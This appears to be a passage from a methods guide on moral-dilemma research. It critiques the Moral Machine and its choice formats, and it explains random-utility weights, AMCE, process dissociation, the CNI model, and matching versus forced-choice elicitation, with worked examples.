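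They also suggest a more realistic kind of question. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One driving program would cut this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Each program kills 20 people, so the choice is only about how to share the risk. This kind of question doesn't involve failed brakes, and car makers face a similar choice whenever they decide how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

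### When equal treatment is an option

In 2017 a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by age or other personal features. The Moral Machine did not offer an option for people who agreed. Bigman and Gray argue that this omission made people appear to want unequal treatment.

In their main study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered questions about how to program self-driving cars. Half had to choose between two groups, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. For example, 87.7% would save women over men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did so for men and women, as did about 80% for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every one of the eight questions except whether to save more people or fewer.

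Bigman and Gray realized that people might have liked the third option just because it didn't mention killing. In a second study of 843 Americans, they reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

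In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only factors such as the number of lives to one that also considered age, gender and status. That result is weaker than it looks because people had to accept or reject age, gender and status together. Someone willing to favor children but appalled at favoring the rich would have had to reject the second car.

Bigman and Gray's best argument is a thought experiment about race. If a game forced people to choose between Black and white pedestrians, the combined answers might show a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean anyone wanted cars to discriminate by race.

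In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's article, the Moral Machine team pointed out that visitors could have ignored age by deciding every round on other grounds. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero. The team also objected to the phrase "treat equally", which sounds kind, although it would be just as accurate to say that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people. When Bigman and Gray used a less flattering wording, support for equality fell by between 16 and 27 percentage points on half the questions.

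The team also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could adjust after a session to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was equal treatment for gender, fitness, role and intervention, all of which had shown weak effects in the game. For species, number, age and law, most people kept a clear preference. Social status was the exception, since visitors had favored executives in the game but chose equal treatment on the slider.

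These sliders aren't neutral, because they started at positions estimated from the visitor's own choices, which may have pulled the final answers towards those choices, and the midpoint had no label. Still, the two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Most people don't want a car to consider gender, fitness or social status, and a car maker who relied on the forced choices alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about status. The two sides disagree mainly about age, where the answer seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

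An equal-treatment option also needs a precise meaning. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, had 217 students discuss whether a car should put passengers first, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally, and they describe the third option as randomization. But equal treatment could also mean ignoring age and gender while always saving the larger group, which a car that picks at random could not do. People may also choose equality as a polite way to avoid answering. It would help to state what the car will do and who may still die. Offering the option to a random half of the participants would also let the researcher measure how much it changes the answers.

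### When a compromise is an option

Even if the car treats the groups equally, it still has to kill one of them. A compromise offers a different outcome. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MoralAltDataset, a collection of 307 dilemmas for studying what happens when people can choose a compromise. About half are adapted from film plots, and the rest involve decisions that an AI system might face.

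Each dilemma began with two opposing options, and the researchers added two more. One was a compromise that used a concrete rule to keep an important aim from each side. The other reframed the problem, for instance by bringing in someone the original options had left out. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and the AI model GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

Five people judged each dilemma with all four options, and a separate group judged it with only the original two. The options appeared in random order, and the researchers recorded the majority's choice. The compromise won in 34.8% of the dilemmas with human-written alternatives and 37.8% of those with alternatives written by GPT-5. The reframed option won in 25.6% and 24.5%, respectively. The two original options together won in slightly under 40%, an average of just under 20% each, which is well below the compromise's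 share.

These are percentages of dilemmas, not people. Two of the four options were new, so picking at random would have given the new options 50%. They received about 60%, a modest lead that came entirely from the compromises. The study had only 31 participants, most of them women and none over 34. The comparison was also uneven, because the writers had to make the new options realistic and ethically defensible, while the original options represented opposite sides of a conflict.

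Even so, the added options somewhat changed which values the choices seemed to reflect. In the film dilemmas, an AI model's labels for the chosen options included "wisdom" 5.8 percentage points more often and "justice" 3.7 points less often than in the two-option version.

Compromise was much less popular in the film dilemmas about safety and security, where people rarely picked either new option. The result may therefore not apply to dilemmas about burning buildings and failed brakes. However, Choi and colleagues cite an experiment with dilemmas about war in which 71% of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option at least once.

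Whether to offer a compromise depends on what the researcher wants to learn. To find out what people would actually recommend, the researcher should include the options they would have in real life. To measure how much of one value a person would give up for another, a series of partial compromises may be more informative than two extremes. Leaving compromises out makes sense when none would be possible, but the researcher should then explain why in the scenario. Otherwise, players will spend their effort looking for one.

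### How much wording and order matter

Several of the wording effects are large enough to reverse a majority. Jiang and Harvey cite a 20-point gap between saying one would act and calling the act permissible. Support for equality dropped by a similar amount, 16 to 27 points, but the wording may not explain the whole drop because Bigman and Gray recruited participants differently for their two studies.

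Instructions can affect answers too. Choi and colleagues first told AI models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and likely to resolve the conflict. When they removed these criteria, all 12 models chose the compromise and the reframed options less often, by 1 to 13 points. AI models aren't people, but researchers who list criteria for human participants should expect some of the same effect.

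Awad and colleagues found that their estimates were stable regardless of when a round came in the session or which side of the screen an option was on. This is good evidence about averages over millions of people, but weaker evidence about any one person. One player may become more willing to swerve after a few rounds and another less willing, and these changes would cancel out in the average but not in the estimates for each player.

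An extra option can also change how people see the original ones. Choi and colleagues cite a study of the trolley problem in which people were much less willing to divert the trolley when they could sacrifice themselves instead. Perhaps people who won't give up their own life feel less entitled to give up a stranger's. In a game, seeing the self-sacrifice version first could plausibly affect how people answer the ordinary version.

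### Faults to look for in a set of scenarios

Researchers often reuse published dilemmas, so their faults can spread through a field. In *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, Körner and Deutsch (2022) found several faults in the trolley-type dilemmas that psychologists use most.

The most serious fault is that the rule-following answer always means doing nothing, and the answer that saves more lives always means acting. A person who dislikes interfering will therefore look like a deontologist. Körner and Deutsch wrote new dilemmas based on historical events, including some in which acting is the rule-following choice. In one about a kidnapping in the Sahara, paying the ransom saves ten hostages, while refusing protects a larger number of unknown people. A reviewer can check for this fault by counting how often each value is paired with acting.

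Implausible scenarios are another problem. In research that Körner and Deutsch cite, the trolley dilemma amused about a third of participants and the footbridge dilemma about two thirds. People were less willing to break a moral rule when the options and their consequences were hard to believe. A player who doubts that a heavy man would stop a trolley may refuse to push him for that reason alone. Körner and Deutsch tested their historical dilemmas on 789 people, who found them more realistic, less absurd and more engaging than the usual ones. Because these dilemmas are based on real events, though, some participants may know how they ended.

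Details that look minor can change what a choice means. A reviewer should check whether the person choosing would benefit from the sacrifice, as on a lifeboat, because the choice may then reflect self-interest as well as moral views. Whether the victim would die anyway also matters. In Körner and Deutsch's dilemma about conjoined twins, both infants will die unless someone sacrifices one of them, and agreeing to that is very different from agreeing to kill a healthy stranger. A set of scenarios that includes only emergencies is a weak basis for general conclusions about moral preferences.

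The quickest test may be for the reviewer to play the game several times, each time as someone with a different moral view. One player could always save the larger number, another could refuse to consider age or status, and a third could never take an action that kills. If two players give the same answers, the scenarios don't distinguish their views. If a player repeatedly faces rounds where every answer misrepresents their view, the game is missing an option.

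## Calculating value weights from choices

To calculate value weights from the choices people make in a game, the researcher needs a model of how people choose. A common one is the random-utility model, which assumes that each option has a score for the person choosing, and that people are more likely to pick an option the higher its score is. The researcher sees only the choices and estimates the scores from them.

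### From scores to probabilities

The score of option A is the weighted sum of its features:

V(A) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is the amount of one feature. It can be a count, such as the number of people saved, or 1 if the option has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the value weight of that feature. A feature with a positive weight attracts people to an option, one with a negative weight puts them off, and one with a weight of zero makes no difference.

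The chance that someone picks A over B depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

Here exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. When the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the chance of choosing A is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. It rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

The "random" in the model's name refers to everything that affects a choice but isn't in the score, such as a passing mood, a misread picture or a consideration the researcher left out. The model adds a random amount to each score and assumes the person picks the option with the higher total. The formula above follows if the random amounts have a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

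To get from choices to weights, the researcher turns the formula round:

V(A) − V(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

where ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes exp.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people play a rescue game and 73 of them save two adults instead of one. If each life saved adds the same weight to an option's score, the two options' scores differ by the weight of one life, which is ln(73/27), or about 1.0.

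In another pair, 62 of 100 people choose to save a child instead of an adult. Each option saves one life, so the value of a life cancels out, and the remaining gap of ln(62/38), or about 0.49, is the extra weight given to a child's life.

The weights mean little on their own, because they depend on how much randomness there is in the choices. If a fifth of the players had clicked at random, the 73% would have fallen to about 68% and the 62% to about 60%, and the weights would have been 0.77 and 0.39. These lower weights would not mean that the players cared less about lives. The ratio between the weights changes much less. It is about one half in both cases, so in this game being a child counts for about half as much as being an additional person.

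The weights can also predict how people would choose in a pair nobody has played yet. Two adults score 2.0 and one child scores 1.49, a gap of about 0.51, so we would expect 62 or 63 people out of 100 to save the two adults.

If only 50 do, the even split, taken at face value, means that one child scores as much as two adults, so being a child is worth 1.0 instead of 0.49. The two estimates can't both be right, but the difference may be due to chance. If a separate group of 100 people answered each of the three pairs, a mismatch at least this large would occur about one time in six even if the model were correct. With 1,000 people per pair, it would very rarely occur by chance.

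The researcher would then have to question whether weights simply add up. Perhaps a second adult adds less than the first, or people feel more protective of a child who is outnumbered. There is some evidence that people don't add up lives one by one. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether to kill one person to save either five or 500. On one reading of the results, the larger number made no difference unless participants were short of time or had to remember a complicated pattern of dots. If every life had added 1.0 to the score, the additional 495 would have outweighed everything else.

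One remedy is to replace the count with its logarithm, so that going from one life to two matters as much as going from 50 to 100. Another is to add a weight for a combination of features, such as "a child facing a larger group". Each change improves the model's fit but increases the amount of data needed to estimate it.

### The average marginal component effect

The AMCE, which the Moral Machine team used, gets around the problem of choosing a formula for the score. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced it for experiments in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. For a feature with two levels,

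AMCE = average of [chance of being picked with the feature − chance of being picked without it]

where the average runs over everyone in the sample, all the other features of the option and all the options it could compete with. If the game assigns features at random, the researcher can estimate this by subtracting one percentage from another. In the child pair, people picked the option with the child 62% of the time and the option with the adult 38% of the time, so the AMCE for "child" is 24 percentage points.

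This number, like the Moral Machine's estimates, depends on how the game pairs its options. If half the rounds had a child in both options or in neither, the AMCE would fall to 12 points.

A feature's effect on the choice also depends on the other features. With the weights from the worked example, replacing an adult with a child raises an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to 62% when the options are otherwise equal. If the option already saves three more people than the other option, the same replacement raises its chance only from 95% to 97%. A game with many such lopsided rounds will therefore produce a small AMCE for "child", even though the value weight stays at 0.49.

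#### How an average can oppose the majority

A positive AMCE does not necessarily mean that most people prefer the attribute. For example, five players might play a game in which every round makes them choose between saving pedestrians and saving car passengers, with either one person or five in each group. Two players always save the pedestrians. The other three save the larger group, or the passengers if the groups are the same size.

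The two groups are the same size in half the rounds. The two pedestrian-savers pick the pedestrians in every round. The other three players pick them only when the pedestrians are the larger group, which is half of the unequal rounds and 25% of all rounds. Across all five players, pedestrians win 55% of the choices and passengers 45%, so the AMCE is +0.1 for pedestrians, even though three of the five players would save the passengers if nothing else differed.

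Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) pointed out this problem in research on elections in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*. Imai (2020) reproduces their example in *Conjoint Controversy*. Two voters always choose a woman, while three choose by party and prefer a man when both candidates are from the same party. In the four contests between a man and a woman, women receive 11 of the 20 votes but lose three contests.

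The AMCE behaves this way because it combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength, which is often useful. For example, nearly everyone might prefer to save a person who is kind to their neighbors over one who isn't, but ignore kindness whenever the number of lives differs. Counting the people who prefer to save the kind person would make kindness look like one of the most important values in the game, even though its AMCE would be close to zero. Ganter argues in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* that the AMCE suits studies of what makes an option more likely to win, but not studies of what people prefer. Researchers who want to know what most people prefer should count how many people choose each option in each pair that differs in only one feature.

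The distinction matters when researchers use AMCEs as a standard for machines. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave each of 75 language model configurations up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas. He calculated nine AMCEs for each configuration and measured their overall distance from the nine human averages. The distance was about 21% smaller for each tenfold increase in model size. But a smaller distance isn't always an improvement. A model that ignores social status is further from the human averages, even though ignoring it was the visitors' most common choice on the sliders.

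### Weights for a group and weights for one person

So far, the example has pooled everyone's answers, but pooled weights may not describe any individual player. Suppose the 100 players fall into three groups. Forty-six always save the larger number and choose at random if the numbers are equal. Twenty-four always save the child and choose at random if there is no child. The other 30 always choose at random.

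These players would produce the same results as before. They would choose two adults over one adult by 73 to 27 (the 46, plus half of the other 54), and the child over the adult by 62 to 38. Between two adults and one child, 61 people would save the adults, almost exactly what the pooled weights predict, even though nobody in this group is weighing fractions of an adult against anything.

A more extreme pair would expose the difference. In a choice between five adults and one child, the pooled weights predict that 97% of people would save the adults, but only 61% of this group still would. This is a good reason to include a few rounds with very unequal numbers. The alternative is to have the same people answer many rounds and estimate each person's weights separately.

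Estimating an individual's weights takes far more answers per person than estimating a group's. With 100 people answering the child pair once each, the margin of error around the pooled weight of 0.49 is about 0.4 in either direction. If one player faces 20 versions of that pair and saves the child in 12, her weight is ln(12/8), or about 0.41. The margin of error is about 0.9, so she may strongly favor children or mildly favor adults. She would need to play about 100 versions to match the precision of the group's estimate. Each additional feature wouldn't require another 100, because one round can vary several features at once, but the 13 rounds of a Moral Machine session are still far too few.

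A perfectly consistent player causes a different problem. If she saves the child in all 20 rounds, her weight is ln(20/0), which is infinite.

Statisticians deal with both problems by partial pooling. They assume people's weights follow a bell curve around the group average, and they estimate each person's weight as a compromise between that average and the person's own choices. Suppose the group average for "child" is 0.49 and the standard deviation between people is 1. Someone who saves the adult in three of four rounds would have a weight of −1.1 based on her answers alone. Partial pooling moves it to about −0.3. After 20 rounds, her own choices would count roughly five times as much as the group average.

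This usually makes predictions more accurate overall, but less accurate for people with unusual values. A player whose values are far from everyone else's looks more ordinary than she is until she has answered many questions. That bias does little harm in a study of group differences, but it could do a lot in a system meant to act for her. A program that chooses each question based on her earlier answers can reduce the number of rounds she needs.

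### Process dissociation

A single choice in a trolley problem combines two attitudes that a researcher may want to measure separately. Someone who pushes the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about saving five lives or very little about killing one. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, give the example of people with psychopathic traits, who choose the sacrifice more often than others do but are unlikely to be more devoted to the common good.

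Process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted from memory research, separates these possibilities by adding congruent dilemmas to incongruent ones. In an incongruent dilemma, a harmful act does more good than harm, as when killing one person saves five. In a congruent dilemma, the act does more harm than good, as when killing one person spares five others a broken arm. Both utilitarians and people who hold a rule against killing should reject the act in a congruent dilemma.

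The method estimates U, the strength of a person's utilitarian tendency, and D, the strength of the deontological one. It assumes that U is the chance that consequences decide the answer. If they don't, D is the chance that the person rejects the harm regardless of the consequences. If neither happens, the person accepts it. This gives two equations:

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U)D

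Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives U. Dividing P(reject harm, incongruent) by 1 − U then gives D.

Suppose two people each reject the harm in four out of ten incongruent dilemmas. An ordinary trolley study would class them as equally utilitarian. The first person rejects it in nine out of ten congruent dilemmas, so U is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and D is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The second rejects it in only five out of ten, so U is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and D is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. The second person hardly responds to consequences and is more willing to accept harm than the first.

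In *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* (2025), the averages were 0.19 for U and 0.47 for D. Putting those numbers back into the equations implies that participants accepted the harmful act in roughly 43% of the dilemmas where it would do more harm than good, which is surprisingly high. Some participants were probably careless, and others may have disagreed with the researchers about which outcome was worse.

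### The CNI model

Process dissociation can't distinguish a person who follows a rule against harm from one who generally prefers not to act, because both refuse to push the man off the footbridge. The CNI model separates the two by adding dilemmas in which the moral norm requires action. Its three parameters are sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I).

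Each basic story comes in four versions. In one story, the player runs a hospital where a student with a weak immune system has caught a virus. In two versions, the player can stop the virus with a medication that will kill her. In the other two, she will die unless the player takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and elderly people in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other.

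| What the norm says about acting | What acting would do | Chance that the player acts |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids it | Kill the student to stop a deadly virus | C + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) |
| Forbids it | Kill the student to stop stomach cramps | (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) |
| Requires it | Save the student and risk spreading stomach cramps | C + (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) |
| Requires it | Save the student and risk spreading a deadly virus | (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) |

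The equations apply three probabilities in order. With probability C, the player chooses based on consequences. Otherwise, the player follows the norm with probability N. If the player uses neither, they do nothing with probability I and act with probability 1 − I. An I above 0.5 means a preference for inaction.

Suppose a group acts in 51%, 21%, 79% and 49% of the four versions, in the order of the table. Making the virus deadly raises the rate of giving the medication from 21% to 51%, so C is 0.30. When the costs of acting exceed the benefits, the rate is 21% if the norm forbids acting and 49% if the norm requires it. This difference of 0.28 equals (1 − C)N, so N is 0.40. The remaining equation gives an I of 0.5, which means no preference between acting and not acting.

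The model can be partly checked because it has four equations and three unknowns. The severity of the virus should shift the rate of acting by the same amount whether the norm forbids or requires action. Here the shift is 30 points in both cases. This check can't show whether people take forbidding norms more seriously than requiring ones, because the model has a single N for both. Gawronski and Ng accept that this could distort the results.

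#### What the extra parameter has shown

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits scored lower on all three parameters, including sensitivity to consequences. These people's "utilitarian" answers to trolley problems therefore don't come from greater concern for the number of lives saved.

The review also helps to explain how asking participants what they would do, rather than what is acceptable, affects their answers. When people say what they would do, they are less sensitive to norms but more inclined to do nothing. In a trolley problem, the first change makes them more likely to act and the second makes them less likely to, so the two can cancel out or produce a difference in either direction.

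Among 702 Polish participants, sensitivity to consequences was more strongly related to answers in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma, and the reverse was true of sensitivity to norms. A game with only switch dilemmas would therefore poorly measure how much its players care about norms.

#### Problems with the scores

The order of the gates is arbitrary. If norms come before consequences, the equations fit the same four percentages equally well, but N becomes 0.28 and C becomes 0.42. The group that seemed to care more about norms now seems to care more about consequences. Gawronski and Ng report that reversing the order did not change the findings of the original CNI studies, which compared groups and conditions. This supports comparing people with each other, but it doesn't justify concluding that someone puts norms first because their N is higher than their C.

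A simpler method, the CAN algorithm, does without the order. C is the rate of acting in dilemmas where the benefits of acting outweigh the harms, minus the rate where the harms outweigh the benefits. N is the rate where the norm requires action, minus the rate where it forbids it. A is the overall rate of acting. For the invented group, C is 0.30, N is 0.28 and A is 0.50. But the three scores tend to be correlated, so a real effect on one can show up as a false effect on another unless the researcher controls for the other two.

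The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin also objected that the CNI model can estimate I only if people sometimes go against consequences and norms at once, for example by killing the student to prevent stomach cramps or by letting her die to prevent them. Baron and Goodwin call these responses "perverse". If nobody gives them, (1 − C)(1 − N) is zero and I drops out of every equation. Gawronski and Ng dislike the word, since people may have reasons for such answers, but they accept the mathematical point. The model therefore works worst for people whose answers are the most coherent, which is awkward for a measure of moral preference.

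Scoring one person also requires many answers from that person. The original set has 24 dilemmas, only six for each version, and a longer set has 48. *The impact of adolescent clinical depression and depressive symptoms on moral thinking* used process dissociation instead, partly because its individual scores are easier to use in further statistical analyses.

### From a choice to a moral principle

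The parameters have names that sound like moral principles, but Quinlan and Cohen argue that reading them that way, such as by calling someone with a high C a utilitarian, depends on three assumptions that researchers rarely test. The exclusivity assumption is that people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning. The prescriptive assumption is that a given kind of reasoning always leads to the same answer, so that utilitarian reasoning, for example, always leads to pulling the lever. The infallibility assumption is that people never make mistakes in applying their reasoning.

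Suppose half the participants in a trolley study pull the lever. The usual interpretation is that half are reasoning as utilitarians and half as deontologists. But they could all be guessing, or asking what a brave or kind person would do, unless we make the exclusivity assumption. They could also all be utilitarians who make mistakes half the time, which only the infallibility assumption rules out. An error rate that high is far-fetched, but a lower one is plausible.

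The prescriptive assumption fails even among philosophers, since Thomson's appeal to rights is a deontological argument for the answer that psychologists label "utilitarian". Quinlan and Cohen also cite a study in which five professional philosophers examined a widely used set of dilemmas and found that fewer than half offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

Quinlan and Cohen use these arguments mainly against the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which says that slow, deliberate reasoning tends to produce utilitarian judgments and fast emotion tends to produce deontological ones. One experiment they review asked people for an immediate answer and then a considered one. Both answers were "utilitarian" in about 74% of cases, and people switched from a "deontological" answer to a "utilitarian" one in only about 11%. So a "utilitarian" answer is poor evidence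 that someone deliberated.

They argue that process dissociation and the CNI model rely on the same assumptions. The researcher still decides in advance which answer counts as sensitivity to consequences, and the equations don't account for someone who tries to choose based on consequences but makes a mistake.

A calculation supports the complaint about slips. Imagine a player who always wants the best overall outcome but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. She acts in 90% of the dilemmas where acting does more good than harm and in 10% of those where it does more harm than good. The CNI equations give her a C of 0.8, an N of 0 and an I of 0.5. Another player follows the consequences 80% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. His rates and scores are identical to hers, although he is less committed to the best outcome. The random-utility model has the same limitation, because carelessness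 and indifference shrink its weights in the same way.

Defenders of the CNI model had already answered a related criticism. Other researchers had found that participants often saw different norms or costs in the dilemmas than the designers intended. Gawronski and Ng replied that the parameters describe patterns in people's answers, not what goes on in their minds. A high N means that someone's answers conform to a rule about harm, whether or not the person thinks of the rule. They did check whether changing the norms and consequences changed people's answers, and they recommend dropping one story, about an abduction, where the change in norms didn't work as intended.

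This is a good defense of the model as a way of describing choices. If C is only the share of answers that follow the described consequences, it doesn't matter whether other kinds of reasoning exist or whether people make mistakes. But a researcher who relies on this defense can say only that a group's answers became more sensitive to consequences, not that the group became more utilitarian, which is what many readers want to infer. The defense is also hard to apply consistently. Gawronski and Ng themselves use CNI results to argue against the dual-process theory, which is a theory about the mind, and that step needs further assumptions about which mental processes would produce which patterns.

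Quinlan and Cohen prefer a single-process explanation, psychological value theory, which Cohen helped develop. On this theory, people compare how much they value each option, and their sense of each value fluctuates. They gather evidence until one option seems clearly more valuable, so choices between options of similar value take longer and produce more errors. Quinlan and Cohen say the theory accounts for more than 90% of the variation in both choices and response times. They explain the reluctance to push the man off the footbridge as a bias towards inaction, without appealing to a moral rule.

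Such a bias is easy to add to the random-utility model. The 42-country survey's figures of 81% at the switch and 51% on the footbridge correspond to score gaps of 1.45 and 0.04, so a penalty of 1.41 for pushing would account for the difference. But the calculation would be the same if the penalty represented a rule against using people as a means. Response times may help test how people reach a decision, but they don't show why people are averse to pushing a man off a bridge.

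More choices can narrow down the explanations. If a player refuses to push the man to save five people, the researcher can raise the number to 50 and then to 5,000. If each life adds to the score, the lives saved will eventually outweigh even a large fixed penalty for pushing, and the player should switch, whereas someone with an absolute rule against pushing should refuse every time. A player who keeps refusing may just find the scenario implausible, so it is worth asking him about that before classing him as a deontologist.

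## How the response format changes the answer, and what refusals mean

To measure how much more someone values a child's life than an adult's, a researcher can ask how many adults one program would have to save to be as good as another that saves 100 children. Psychologists call this method matching, and it avoids having to infer the ratio from a series of choices. Someone who answers 150 counts a child as one and a half adults, and someone who answers 100 counts them equally.

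Matching and forced choice often give different results, which wouldn't happen if people had one fixed preference and reported it accurately. In some formats, a large share of people also reject the trade-off altogether.

### Choosing between options that people have made equal

Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, had the same people use both methods. Their first study began with 1,007 people on two Swedish university campuses. Participants read about pairs of medical projects that differed in one respect, such as the patients' age, and filled in a missing number of patients or a missing survival rate to make the projects equally attractive. At least a month later, 151 of them chose between the projects they had made equal. Someone who had written "150 adults", for example, then chose between 150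 adults and 100 children. The instructions encouraged anyone who still found the projects equal to flip a coin. A second study repeated the procedure with 435 Americans online, who made their choices straight after matching.

If the two methods measured the same thing, people would have chosen each project about half the time. The table shows how often people chose the group named first.

| Groups compared | Sweden | United States |
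|---|---|---|
| Children over adults | 80% | 88% |
| Women over men | 85% | 82% |
| Other patients over smokers and drinkers | 83% | 83% |
| Own country's patients over foreign ones | 90% | 88% |
| Existing patients over future ones | 81% | 86% |
| No side effects over a small risk of a deadly one | 71% | 76% |
| Patients whose disease the participant partly caused over others | 67% | not tested |
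| Patients sure to die untreated over those with a 30% chance | 79% | 46% |

Only the last result failed to hold up in the second study. The rest fit the prominence effect, in which people give more weight to the most important feature when choosing between options than when matching them in value. Paul Slovic described it in 1975, after participants adjusted pairs of baseball players until the two seemed equally valuable and then mostly picked the player with the better batting average.

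These choices show which group people prefer, but not how strongly. Someone who has set two projects to be equally good may choose the children every time because they feel only slightly more sympathy for them. In the American study, 83% of those who had valued children more highly chose to save fewer children rather than more adults, but nobody asked whether they would still have done so if the other project had saved twice as many adults. Erlandsson and colleagues also suggest that the number 100, printed next to the blank, may have pulled people's answers towards it. If so, some people valued children more than their written answers indicated, and their choices were more accurate.

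Choosing and matching give very different value weights. Of the 409 Americans who had matched men and women equally, 337 chose to save the 100 women, which the formula from the last section converts to a weight of ln(337/72), or about 1.5, for being a woman. Matching gives the same people a weight of zero. For age, 212 of the 241 people who had matched children and adults equally chose the children, which gives a weight of about 2.0. Judging by these choices alone, gender matters about three quarters as much as age. Yet 95% of participants had treated men and women as equal when matching, compared with 57% for children and adults.

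A weight calculated from rounds with equal-sized groups therefore measures how reliably a feature breaks ties. To find out what people would give up for that feature, a game needs rounds in which the favored group is smaller. The American study had almost no such rounds for gender, because only 15 people had valued women more highly. Nine of those 15 chose the smaller group of women.

Erlandsson and colleagues think that people mainly want to give answers they can defend. In a matching task, equal numbers are easy to defend. A forced choice has no neutral answer, so people pick whichever side is easier to justify. This fits the earlier finding that almost everyone chose equal treatment of men and women when researchers offered that option.

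Matching has problems of its own. About 16% of the Americans gave numbers implying that an adult's life was worth more than a child's, but 66 of these 67 people saved the children when they had to choose. Many probably got the scale backwards, for example by writing 75 to mean that an adult counts for three quarters of a child. An answer of 100 can also be ambiguous, since it may come from someone who finds the question too hard or doesn't want to think about it.

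### Choosing in order to look good

If people choose what they can defend, their answers should depend on who is watching and on how much it costs to make a good impression. Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences Under Image Concerns*, built a model of this and tested it. In the model, a person's satisfaction with a choice is

(ve − c)a + µv̂(a)

where a is 1 if the person does a good deed and 0 otherwise. The benefit to others is e, the person's concern for that benefit is v, and the cost of the deed is c. The last term is about image: v̂(a) is how caring an observer would think the person is after seeing the choice, and µ is how much the person minds. The observer can be someone else, or the same person later on, looking back for evidence of their own character.

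The model compares two ways of asking. A direct question offers one price, such as €100 to give up a donation. With a price list, the participant makes a decision at every price in a range, such as €0 to €200, and a random draw determines which decision counts.

Suppose that, leaving image aside, the donation is worth €150 to Alex and €80 to Bob, and that being taken for someone like Alex is worth €25 to Bob. If Bob turns down €100 in answer to the direct question, he loses €20, but the better image can make up for that, so he will sometimes donate. On the list, he would have to refuse every price that Alex refuses to be taken for someone like Alex. Alex can avoid being mistaken for Bob by refusing every price up to €180. Refusing the same prices would cost Bob an average of €25, which is all the better image is worth to him, so he takes any price above €80. When people care only a little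 about their image, the direct question therefore produces more donations.

Now suppose the image is worth €100 to Bob, and half of the people around him are like Alex. If a direct question offers him €190, donating would cost him €110 more than the donation itself is worth to him. That is more than the image is worth, so he takes the money. Refusing every price on the list would cost him only about €36 on average, because the draw will probably pick a price well below €200. Even if everyone else also refuses every price and he earns only half of the image, that half is worth €50 to him, so he still refuses. So when people care a lot about their image, the list produces more donations than the direct question.

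The prediction that the two formats swap places depends partly on assuming only two types of people. Bénabou and colleagues show that with a full range of types, the list still produces more moral choices when image concerns are strong, but either format can produce more when they are weak.

In the experiment, 697 people at the University of Bonn chose between money for themselves and a €350 donation to a charity in India. The donation would pay to treat five tuberculosis patients, which the researchers calculated would save one life on average. Some participants chose directly between the donation and €100, and others completed a list with 21 prices from €0 to €200. The researchers carried out the decisions of one randomly drawn pair in each session.

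The experimenters also varied how public the decisions were. In the private version, a participant who knew nothing about the choices handed out payments in envelopes, so even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. In the public version, a committee of three watched as the choices appeared on a wall and the participants read them aloud.

In private, 59% of people gave up €100 for the donation when asked directly, compared with 48% on the list. In public, the list produced more donations, with 72% compared with 63% for the direct question. Neither gap is quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.065 and p = 0.070). There is stronger evidence that publicity affects the two formats differently. It raised donations by 24 percentage points on the list but only four in the direct question, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. When the researchers replaced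 the donation with a voucher for the university shop, the format made no significant difference, as one would expect if concern about image caused the original pattern.

The list also showed that 26% of people refused every price, up to €200, when they answered in private, and 44% did in public. Bénabou and colleagues treat the 26% as an upper limit on the share who put human life beyond any price, since some of them might have accepted a larger sum. Someone who analyzed only the public answers might conclude that the share is nearly half.

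The predicted reversal depends on people giving up real money, so it may not occur in hypothetical games, but people playing those games are surely still tempted to refuse every price.

### Weighing lives against cash in Ghana and Kenya

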